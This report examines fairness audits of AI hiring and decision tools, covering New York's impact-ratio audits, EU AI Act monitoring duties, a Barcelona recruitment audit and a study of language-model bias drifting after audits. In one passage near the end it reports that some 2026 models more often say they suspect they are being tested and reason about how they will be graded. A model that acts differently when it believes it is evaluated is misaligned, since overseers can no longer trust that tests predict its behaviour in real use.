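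Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had earlier published similar reassuring totals. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested.

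On that test, 10.62% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants and 5.32% disadvantaged Asian applicants. The positions that disadvantaged Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

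Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
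| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, against a different group, while the combined figures look perfect.

The study did not test any audit under Local Law 144. All the data predates enforcement and comes from a single vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and nobody measured who would have done the jobs well. The result is relevant to New York because the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers in the same way. An auditor who follows it could publish a respectable ratio for a tool that fails in one job out of ten. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require results for each position. This seems arithmetically right to me, but small employers would often have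 too few applicants per job to get a meaningful ratio.

The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than expected by chance if the decisions were independent. Data from an earlier experiment with fictitious applicants at 108 large US companies showed no such excess. An employer can't detect this pattern by auditing its own records, which include only its own rejections, but the vendor can because it holds the results for all its customers.

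### What the EU requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the main monitoring duty on that vendor (the "provider" under the Act). The Act treats software for recruiting and selecting job applicants as high-risk, and three of its articles govern such systems once they are in use.

Article 72 requires the provider to run a documented monitoring system under a written plan. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

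Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the employer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also use those instructions to monitor the system's operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must alert the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

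Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority, usually within 15 days of learning of them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify.

| | New York City | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Employer | Provider |
| Schedule | An audit within the past year | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime |
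| Fairness metric | Impact ratio | None specified |
| Criterion | None | No numerical threshold |
| Response to a bad result | None | Suspension of risky systems, incident reports |
| Start for hiring tools | July 2023 | December 2027 |

The EU's arrangement is weak because the provider often lacks the data it needs. In the hiring office, the provider knows which version of the model is running and can see the scores, while the employer knows which names the recruiters added or removed, whom they interviewed and whom they hired. Calculating the ratio of 0.77 from application to interview requires the employer's records and data on the applicants' groups, which was often missing in New York. A provider that sees only its own shortlists could at best calculate the ratio of 0.90, and might sincerely report that it had found no problem.

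Article 72 allows for data from deployers, but Article 26 does not list the records an employer must hand over. Deployers can also lack information about the systems they use. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found that a Barcelona employment agency could not see its vendor's matching logic. Contracts could close some of these gaps. Washington Legal Foundation advises American employers to secure audit support and notice of changes from their vendors, and a European provider would want a reciprocal clause that gives it interview and hiring results.

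Incident reports are unlikely to make up for missing measurements. An impact ratio that falls from 0.90 to 0.77 over a year does not attract attention the way a death or a system failure does, and the 15 days for reporting begin only once somebody has noticed. The provider also has to decide what counts as a bad ratio, because EU law has no numerical equivalent of the four-fifths rule, as Galdón-Clavell notes.

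### The delayed timetable and the missing standards

Employers and providers originally had to start complying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

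The dates for AI inside regulated products are less clear. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to providers of some of these systems since 2 August 2026. A company that sells AI as part of a product should therefore check the regulation itself before assuming it has two more years.

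Legislators postponed the rules partly to give companies time to get the standards and guidelines they need, according to Danish Standards. One of these standards, prEN 18283 on managing bias in AI systems, is still a draft. The requirements for the monitoring plan have also become less prescriptive. The 2024 Act instructed the European Commission to adopt a common template by February 2026, but the Commission's proposal for the amendment dropped the harmonised plan to give providers more flexibility, and the Commission has announced guidelines on monitoring. This flexibility suits a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices, but it also means that two providers of similar hiring tools could comply while monitoring different metrics at different intervals.

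## Following job candidates through a whole hiring process in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds job candidates for local employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, so the agency is the deployer and TalentClue is the provider. In August 2026 Galdón-Clavell published an audit of the whole service, from the employer's vacancy to the hire. The audit is much broader than the test New York City requires.

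Women were hired at close to their share of registrations between 2017 and 2022, making up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. For full-time jobs, however, analysts shortlisted women only about three-quarters as often as men. It is unclear from the records whether the software, the analysts or something else caused this gap.

### Seven stages and their missing records

| Stage | Who decides | What is missing |
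|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns it to one analyst | Agency | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | Analyst | The keywords |
| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | Analyst and platform | The filters used, and how the platform matches and ranks people |
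| 5. TalentClue returns a list of profiles | Platform | The people it left out |
| 6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist | Analyst | The reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the results |

The fourth stage is the most worrying because analysts can filter candidates by sex and age. An analyst could have excluded every woman from a search without leaving a record.

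Galdón-Clavell calls the audit "end-to-end", but for most of these stages she could only describe the risks. Her figures cover the points at which the database records a candidate as registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded.

The agency's rules now address two of the gaps, on paper. Barcelona Activa's 2025 conditions for employers, *Servicio de Gestión del Talento*, prohibit discriminatory vacancies and require employers to report the result of each selection. An employer that fails to report can lose the right to submit new vacancies for three months.

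### The data and the tests

The audit uses about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so someone an analyst considered for ten jobs appears ten times. An entry can include the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education, and the job's sector, salary band and contract type.

Galdón-Clavell first compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force, using an official survey. She then calculated impact ratios between groups and used the four-fifths rule as a benchmark. For each gap she ran a chi-square test, or Fisher's exact test for small groups. Both estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. They also assume the entries are independent, which is doubtful when the same person can appear many times. The results are therefore probably less certain than the published p-values suggest.

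Finally, she split the data by sector, salary, contract type, education and age to check for other explanations. For example, if analysts shortlisted fewer women only because women were in more competitive sectors, the gap should disappear within each sector.

The audit's EU funding conditions restricted it to fairness. Galdón-Clavell identified privacy and governance as risks that deserved follow-up but did not measure them. She also has a commercial interest in the subject, since she founded and runs Eticas, which sells audits. IAPP's *Gemma Galdon-Clavell*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association, describes the company's software for automated monitoring. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives the company's severity thresholds for one worked example, leaks of personal data, but the company keeps the rest in-house. The Barcelona audit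 is easier to check because it mostly relies on selection rates and the familiar 0.80 benchmark.

### Balanced hires and unequal shortlists

The shares of registered and hired candidates imply an impact ratio of about 0.93 for women, and the difference is not statistically significant. The shortlists look quite different:

| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
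| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Galdón-Clavell presents this contrast as her central result and argues that an audit of the totals would have declared the system fair. I think that is only partly right, because the total that looks fair counts hires, while the ratios in the table are for shortlisting. Analysts shortlisted women less often than men in all four age groups, with ratios of 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so a total for shortlisting would probably have shown a gap too. The contrast comes partly from splitting the data and partly from looking at an earlier stage.

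The hiring figure is also the less reliable of the two, because employers did not systematically report whom they hired. By a simple calculation, a difference of 1.7 percentage points would be statistically significant unless there were fewer than about 3,300 hires, which is less than 1% of the entries. Finding no significant difference in so small a group is weak evidence of equal treatment.

The comparison by contract type avoids these problems because both ratios describe the same stage. Women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs and much worse for full-time ones, so a combined figure would have understated the full-time gap.

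The results by sector are more extreme. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Galdón-Clavell reports this as a drop of 12.4 points. It can be converted into an impact ratio by comparing how each group's share changed:

$$\frac{14.6/27.0}{85.4/73.0} \approx 0.46$$

In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The same calculation gives men a ratio of about 0.78, so men also fell below the benchmark in one sector, which is easy to miss because the audit mostly discusses women. Fifteen of the twenty sectors showed no significant change in either direction.

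Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) found the same pattern with better controls in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, which tracked recruiters on the website of the Swiss public employment service and adjusted for the candidate characteristics that recruiters could see. Recruiters were 7% less likely to contact women in occupations dominated by men, and 13% less likely to contact men in occupations dominated by women. Because these effects cancelled out, there was no gender gap on average, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*.

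In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose own recruiters contact candidates for employers. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was acceptable overall, at more than 0.80, but men had the advantage in 74 of 87 job categories. The ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing. These ratios do not account for qualifications within a category, so they are weaker evidence of discrimination than the Swiss results.

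### Small groups and missing data

The ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs is just below the 0.80 benchmark. It would have met the benchmark if analysts had shortlisted 7.56% of women instead of 7.43%, about one more in every 770 entries. The gap comes from a large sample, but missing data could easily change whether the ratio meets the benchmark.

A lot of data is missing. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records have no gender, which would leave about 378,000 with one. She also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, or over 480,000 in total, without explaining the difference. The discard rates are also inconsistent, at about 36% for both men and women but at most 13% in any age group. These calculations probably use different subsets of the data, so I would not rely on small differences between their results.

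Much of the evidence on smaller groups is weaker still. Analysts shortlisted 10 of the 285 entries (3.51%) for candidates who chose "non-binary" or "other", against 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34. The gap is large, but the 285 entries may belong to far fewer people, and Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the result indicative. She adds that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. This means very little, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, which would be one or two out of 285.

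The shortlisting ratio compared with Spanish candidates was 0.565 for candidates from other EU countries and 0.631 for those from outside the EU. The audit has no data on language skills, which could explain part of the gap, and 14.5% of records lack a country of origin. The audit gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and the share the agency forwarded as 0.077%. One of these figures must be wrong, because one person out of 242 would be 0.41%.

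People over 55 make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data. Galdón-Clavell lists three possible explanations: they did not register, searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the dataset. The last seems most likely to me, because discrimination usually leaves a few people in the records. An exact zero among half a million entries looks more like an age limit in a database query. If so, the audit could not measure how the service treated older people.

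The most important missing data is on skills, experience and detailed qualifications. Without it, nobody can check whether analysts treated equally suitable men and women alike. Even the education data is puzzling. Analysts shortlisted candidates in seven education categories, from postgraduates to people who had not completed their training, about 40% less often than high school graduates, which may be because employers wanted people for entry-level jobs. Whatever the reason, this pattern would affect women more, because they are a majority of the candidates with degrees but only 37% of those with a secondary certificate.

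### A smaller gap and fewer people shortlisted

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. If both rates halve, the gap between them also halves, but the impact ratio stays the same because women's chances relative to men's have not changed.

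The audit does not give ratios by year, but they can be estimated by assuming that 18% and 9% lie midway between the rates for men and women:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 21.25% | 9.65% |
| Women shortlisted | 14.75% | 8.35% |
| Difference | 6.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The ratio also improved, but by less. If it had stayed at 0.69, the lower overall rate would still have reduced the difference to about 3.2 points. So more than half of the reduction comes from analysts shortlisting fewer people of both sexes. The rest comes from a real improvement in women's chances relative to men's, large enough to move the service from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it. However, the 2017 figure may be unrepresentative because it covers only September to December.

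This makes the five-year ratios harder to interpret. The audit does not split the results for full-time or mid-salary jobs by year, so an employer or regulator cannot tell whether the ratio of 0.758 describes a problem that had mostly disappeared by 2022 or one that had not improved.

Galdón-Clavell uses the change to argue for continuous evaluation, and notes that nobody documented any retraining of the model. That is weak evidence that the software stayed the same, since the agency could not see how TalentClue worked. The Danish study is more informative because Jobindex did not retrain its recommendation model during the 27 months that Kaya and Bogers studied. The ratio among its top recommendations still rose gradually, possibly because the people in the database changed. Testing only after each software update would have missed this drift.

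Continuous testing in Barcelona would have to rely mainly on shortlists, because there are too few hires. According to Barcelona Activa's *The Talent Management service promotes connections between companies and professionals in Barcelona* (2025), the service led to 973 hires in 2024, or about 80 a month. Spread over twenty sectors, that is about four hires per sector a month. At the audit's average volume and the 2022 rate, analysts would shortlist about 750 entries a month.

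### Software, staff or candidates

Galdón-Clavell names three possible sources of the disparities: who was in the pool, how TalentClue filtered it, and how analysts used their discretion. She says the data cannot separate them.

She does rule out one explanation for the gap in full-time jobs, that women and men wanted different jobs. She reasons that analysts, not candidates, chose the matches. But Barcelona Activa told people to apply through a TalentClue link in a vacancy notice from the period, *DIRECCIO RRPP PROTOCOL HOSPITALITY* (2022), and the audit's chart of salary bands refers to the "role applied to". So at least some candidates seem to have chosen their vacancies. Under the 2025 rules, the agency also checks that candidates are interested and available before it sends their details to an employer. Candidates' preferences could therefore explain part of the gap.

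Separating the software's effect from the staff's requires records of both, which Jobindex keeps. Since 2023 its recruiters have seen a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves. The company logs the list, every profile that a recruiter views and everyone they contact. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works there, could compare the recommendations with the recruiters' choices for the same 37,070 jobs. If recruiters had contacted the top recommended candidates, women's ratio would have been 0.710. Among the people they actually contacted, it was 0.854. Recruiters partly corrected the list, so the process would have passed a system-level test even though the software would have failed a component-level one.

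When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.813. That comparison is less reliable because recruiters chose when to skip it, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry.

Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked people on a crowdsourcing platform to choose one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20, and interviewed 12 professional recruiters. They found that giving European and non-European candidates equal visibility in the ranking did not necessarily lead to equal shortlisting. Even if TalentClue could prove that its rankings were balanced, Barcelona Activa would still need to test its own shortlists. To trace a disparity to its source, it would also need to record the keywords and filters the analyst used in each search, the profiles that came back, and the people left out.

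## Language models that change after they have been audited

Barcelona Activa could not see whether TalentClue changed its matching software between 2017 and 2022. Companies that rent a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google are in a similar position. Their software requests a model by name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to, how it runs and when to retire it.

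In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich tested how well a fairness audit of language models holds up over a year. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and could access only one of them in the same way a year later. That model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less, and its other biases had shifted too.

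### An invented venture fund

Facchini prompted each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, gave it a short pitch for a language-learning app, and asked whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Within each comparison, only the founder changed. Thirty-six names suggested a man or a woman of white American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. Each founder had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini submitted each of the resulting 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model and pitch.

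| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

Most of the 248,400 calls made over 13 months come from the last round, which mainly checked whether the results depend on the pitch. The comparison of GPT-4.1 with itself a year later uses 10,800 calls.

Facchini's main metric is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely the amounts vary:

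$$d = \frac{\text{average for elite founders} - \text{average for other founders}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.47. By convention, 0.20 is a small effect and 0.50 a medium one.

### The same model name a year later

Both September rounds used the same dated version of GPT-4.1 and identical prompts. In the table, a positive number means the first group received more money.

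| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite or other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women or men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese or white American name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish or white American name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx or white American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
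| Roma or white American name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British or US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of a French name disappeared, and the penalty for a Chinese university shrank by more than half. The advantage of an elite university also shrank, almost entirely because of the American universities. A Harvard founder received €29,269 more than a Utah founder in 2025 and €17,629 more in 2026, while the gaps between Oxford and Sussex and between Tsinghua and Harbin hardly changed.

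### Successors with the same bias in another form

An employer or fund whose model disappears will usually move to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its successor:

| Original and successor | Elite advantage, d | Elite advantage, euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 to 0.34 | 12,966 to 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 to 0.41 | 32,141 to 21,051 |
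| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 to 0.77 | 31,421 to 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 24,084 to 19,691 |

All the successor models favoured elite founders, but whether the bias grew or shrank can depend on the metric. For Mistral, the effect size d more than doubled even though the gap in euros fell, because the new model's amounts varied much less. For OpenAI, the gap in euros nearly doubled while d stayed about the same. The OpenAI models were measured on the same day, but the other pairs were measured a year apart, so the time between measurements could explain part of their differences.

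DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received to whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 6.8 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33.5 points more often. But among funded founders, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two-thirds.

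The funding rates can be converted into the impact ratio used for hiring tools. Since half the profiles had an elite education, the old model must have funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, a ratio of 0.89. The new model funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not argue that the preference is unfair. But if the groups had been men and women, only the old model would have passed the four-fifths rule.

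### How much could be random variation

GPT-4.1 probably changed, but the evidence for any single change is weak. Taken together, the nine differences between the two September rounds would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). None is statistically significant by itself once Facchini treats the 36 names as the units of evidence and corrects for nine comparisons. This stricter test is appropriate because a model may react to a particular name. Each origin has only six names, and asking about Marie Martin 150 times does not show how the model treats French founders in general.

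The five rows on origin also share a weakness, because they all use the same six white American names for comparison, including Molly Smith and Jake Williams. All five numbers fell, which could mean that the model's answers became less favorable to the five groups or more favorable to the six comparison names.

A harder problem is that a model can vary from day to day, or even within a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite advantage rose from 0.27 in the first half of its September run to 0.42 in the second half, a larger difference than GPT-4.1 showed over a year. The elite advantage of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and that difference does hold up under the stricter test. The model offered exactly €420,000 in 4.7% of its answers in September and 28.2% in October. Facchini repeated each run only once, so the study cannot establish whether Claude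 changed permanently or one day's results were unusual.

GPT-4.1 itself was steadier. Its October results did not differ detectably from September's, and its elite advantage had changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. I would not put much weight on that ratio, because its denominator is a change of only about 0.01. If October's figure had been 0.40 instead of 0.38, the ratio would have been about three.

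The cause is also unknown. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but no document records such a change to GPT-4.1 in this period. Facchini's software did not log which model answered in 2025, so an unannounced switch to another model is also possible. Facchini developed the theory about expiring audits after seeing the results of the first two rounds, so those results support it less strongly than if the theory had come first.

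### How far one invented task generalises

The preference for elite universities is the most robust result, appearing in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, Facchini also tried pitches for delivery software, bookkeeping, energy monitoring, physiotherapy and second-hand children's clothes. Of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, 33 showed a statistically significant preference, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

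The size of the preference varied a lot more. Across pitches, each model's largest effect was between 1.6 and 2.7 times its smallest, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose preference disappeared for one pitch. GPT-4.1's effect in 2025 was only about 1.3 times its effect in 2026. Changing the imaginary product can therefore matter more than waiting a year. However, all the models saw the pitches in the same order, so some of the variation between pitches may have come from the time of day. An employer would learn little about the size of a model's bias for its own vacancies from a figure about start-ups, even a recent one.

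The experiment is also a component-level test. A real fund would have partners who read the proposals, meet the founders and overrule the model. It would probably give the model more than a name, a university and a few sentences about the product, and might let it reason before answering, whereas Facchini switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. ChatGPT generated the names, and nobody checked whether people associate them with the intended groups. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much any real decision changed, though it is good evidence that an audited model can change while customers are using it.

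### Notice periods and the expiry of evidence

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which the study used to access DeepSeek's models. Their stated notice periods for retiring generally available models range from none to six months.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice given to users of an audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
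| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Google made no promise about notice but gave slightly more of it than the two companies that promised six months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, though large customers may have negotiated better terms.

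These periods cover retirements, but providers can also change how a model runs without retiring it, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter. They can also redirect requests for one model to another. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would not know about the change.

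Facchini concludes that audit evidence is no longer valid once the provider changes the model. An audit records how the model behind a given name responded on a certain date. Only the provider decides when to change that model, and neither the customer nor a regulator can tell from the audit report that it has changed. Facchini also reads the EU AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model inside someone else's high-risk system.

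The argument is clearly right about the redirected Gemini model, and no statistics are needed to show it. For the other models, "expires" seems too strong to me, because anyone who read the 2025 audit and expected the 2026 models to favour elite founders would have been right every time. An old audit can still be a useful warning about a kind of bias, but it cannot show that a system meets a numerical criterion, because the size of the bias and where it appears can both change with the next model. Facchini suggests auditing several generations of models together, which would give better evidence of lasting biases but would still not give the customer a current number.

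The argument also doesn't apply to companies that download a model and run it on their own computers, because they decide when the model changes.

### What OpenAI measures on real conversations

Providers have access to user conversations that auditors lack, and OpenAI has published some results from its own. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) used millions of real requests to examine whether a user's name affects the answers to otherwise identical requests. To protect privacy, another model, GPT-4o, read the conversations and reported only general patterns to the researchers.

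The quality of the answers did not depend on the name. GPT-4o classified differences between answers as reflecting a harmful stereotype in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models in some areas. Requests for a story produced the most stereotypes. On a set of public chats, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender but less often for race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain.

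OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic asked about from five political positions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Bias was moderate on emotionally charged questions and slight on neutral ones. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, although the grader was itself a GPT-5 model.

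OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that this number is low partly because most questions aren't about politics. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be 10%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of political questions or the size of the sample.

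OpenAI still runs the names test in 2026, but it no longer measures live use directly. For GPT-5.5, it used a fixed set of more than 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, and compared only male and female names. Because the prompts are meant to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical use. After this division, GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, and the three earlier models in the comparison scored between 0.0088 and 0.0128. GPT-5.5's score is still roughly ten times the 0.1% from 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a biased answer, or the prompts may be harder than OpenAI assumes. OpenAI used the same prompts and division for GPT-5.6.

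OpenAI still uses real traffic in its other safety tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce prohibited content, using a sample that resembled real conversations, with users' identities removed. Some 2026 models also more often say they suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in use harder to predict from tests. OpenAI found that, on a set of alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did, but it hardly ever did so in simulated everyday use.

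### Why outsiders cannot repeat the figures

Figures from live traffic can show whether a problem is common among ChatGPT's users, which invented prompts cannot. But outside researchers cannot check those figures without the private conversations. OpenAI published the instructions it used in the names study so that others could run similar experiments, and anyone can try them on public chats. Such experiments would test the method, but not the claim about 0.1% of cases.

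Comparing results over time is also difficult, because both the models and the tests can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. It also says that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable, because the company's policies, graders and test data change.

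Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that providers should disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outsiders to study how development decisions affect fairness. They want deployers to share information about their users and to test for unfairness in their own settings. This division of work makes sense because even complete access to ChatGPT's traffic would not show an employer whether the model treats job applicants fairly. OpenAI's names study concerns people who ask ChatGPT for help themselves, whereas job applicants never talk to the model and are affected only by what it tells someone else about them.

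The office can build its own test from a stored set of realistic applications. Facchini recommends choosing a fixed model version where one is available, saving the exact prompts, and testing again after every retirement notice or redirect. Because some changes come without notice, the office should also run the test alongside its monthly check of impact ratios. Before relying on any comparison, it should run the test several times on the same model, both on one day and on different days, to measure how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed. Statistical alarms for drift also need this baseline.

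## Automated fairness checks and alarms in running software

Software teams have long used automated tests to catch ordinary faults. When a programmer changes the code, a server runs the tests and blocks the release if one fails. A fairness metric fits easily into this routine. The test runs the new model on a stored set of applications, calculates the demographic parity difference, and passes or fails the model against a set criterion. After release, a scheduled program can repeat the calculation on each week's real decisions and alert someone if the difference is too large.

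The difficulty is choosing what to measure and when to count a result as a failure. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri sort the metrics for running systems into seven types, from data and models to users and business results.

### A release gate at 0.05

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) describes an automated pipeline for models that predict heart disease. The pipeline blocks a release if the demographic parity difference between men and women, or the difference in either error rate, is above 0.05. The fairness audit takes only 41 seconds.

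After release, the pipeline retrains the model if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, a measure of drift, exceeds 0.20. The statistic compares two samples of the same quantity, such as applicants' years of experience last year and this month. It is the largest difference, at any value, between the shares of the two samples at or below that value. If 40% of last year's applicants had three years' experience or less and 62% of this month's do, the statistic is at least 0.22, so the pipeline would retrain the model.

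Hossain and colleagues give little justification for either number. They say they followed earlier fairness research and ran a pilot to balance sensitivity with stability, but they give no figures from the pilot. They later call the fairness thresholds "pragmatic design choices". An earlier stage of the same pipeline accepts a demographic parity difference of up to 0.10. They don't estimate how a gap of 0.05 would affect patients, or how much worse 0.10 would be.

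The reliability of both limits also depends on the amount of data. The main dataset has 303 patients, and the pipeline sets aside a fifth of them, about 61, for validation. Even if half of those were women, a different prediction for one woman would change the women's rate by about three points, so different predictions for two women could determine whether a release goes ahead. When nothing has changed, two samples of 60 patients will still differ by more than the drift limit of 0.20 about one time in eight, but two samples of 200 will do so less than once in a thousand.

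The first model failed the gate with a demographic parity difference of 0.31, although its error rates were equal for men and women. This is possible only if the rate of heart disease in the data differed between the sexes by at least 31 percentage points. The gate therefore blocked the model because one sex was ill more often. Giving some training records more weight reduced the difference to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. A hospital might reasonably prefer the original model. Hossain and colleagues also report that the corrected model's error rates stayed almost equal, which is hard to reconcile with a parity difference of 0.04 when disease rates differ so much.

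The results after release are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, the demographic parity difference stayed at or below 0.05 in production, but a later passage reports a difference of 0.07 with no alert. A new model with a difference of 0.07 would have failed the release gate. The drift results come from a 30-day simulation, so the paper mainly shows that engineers can build such a gate.

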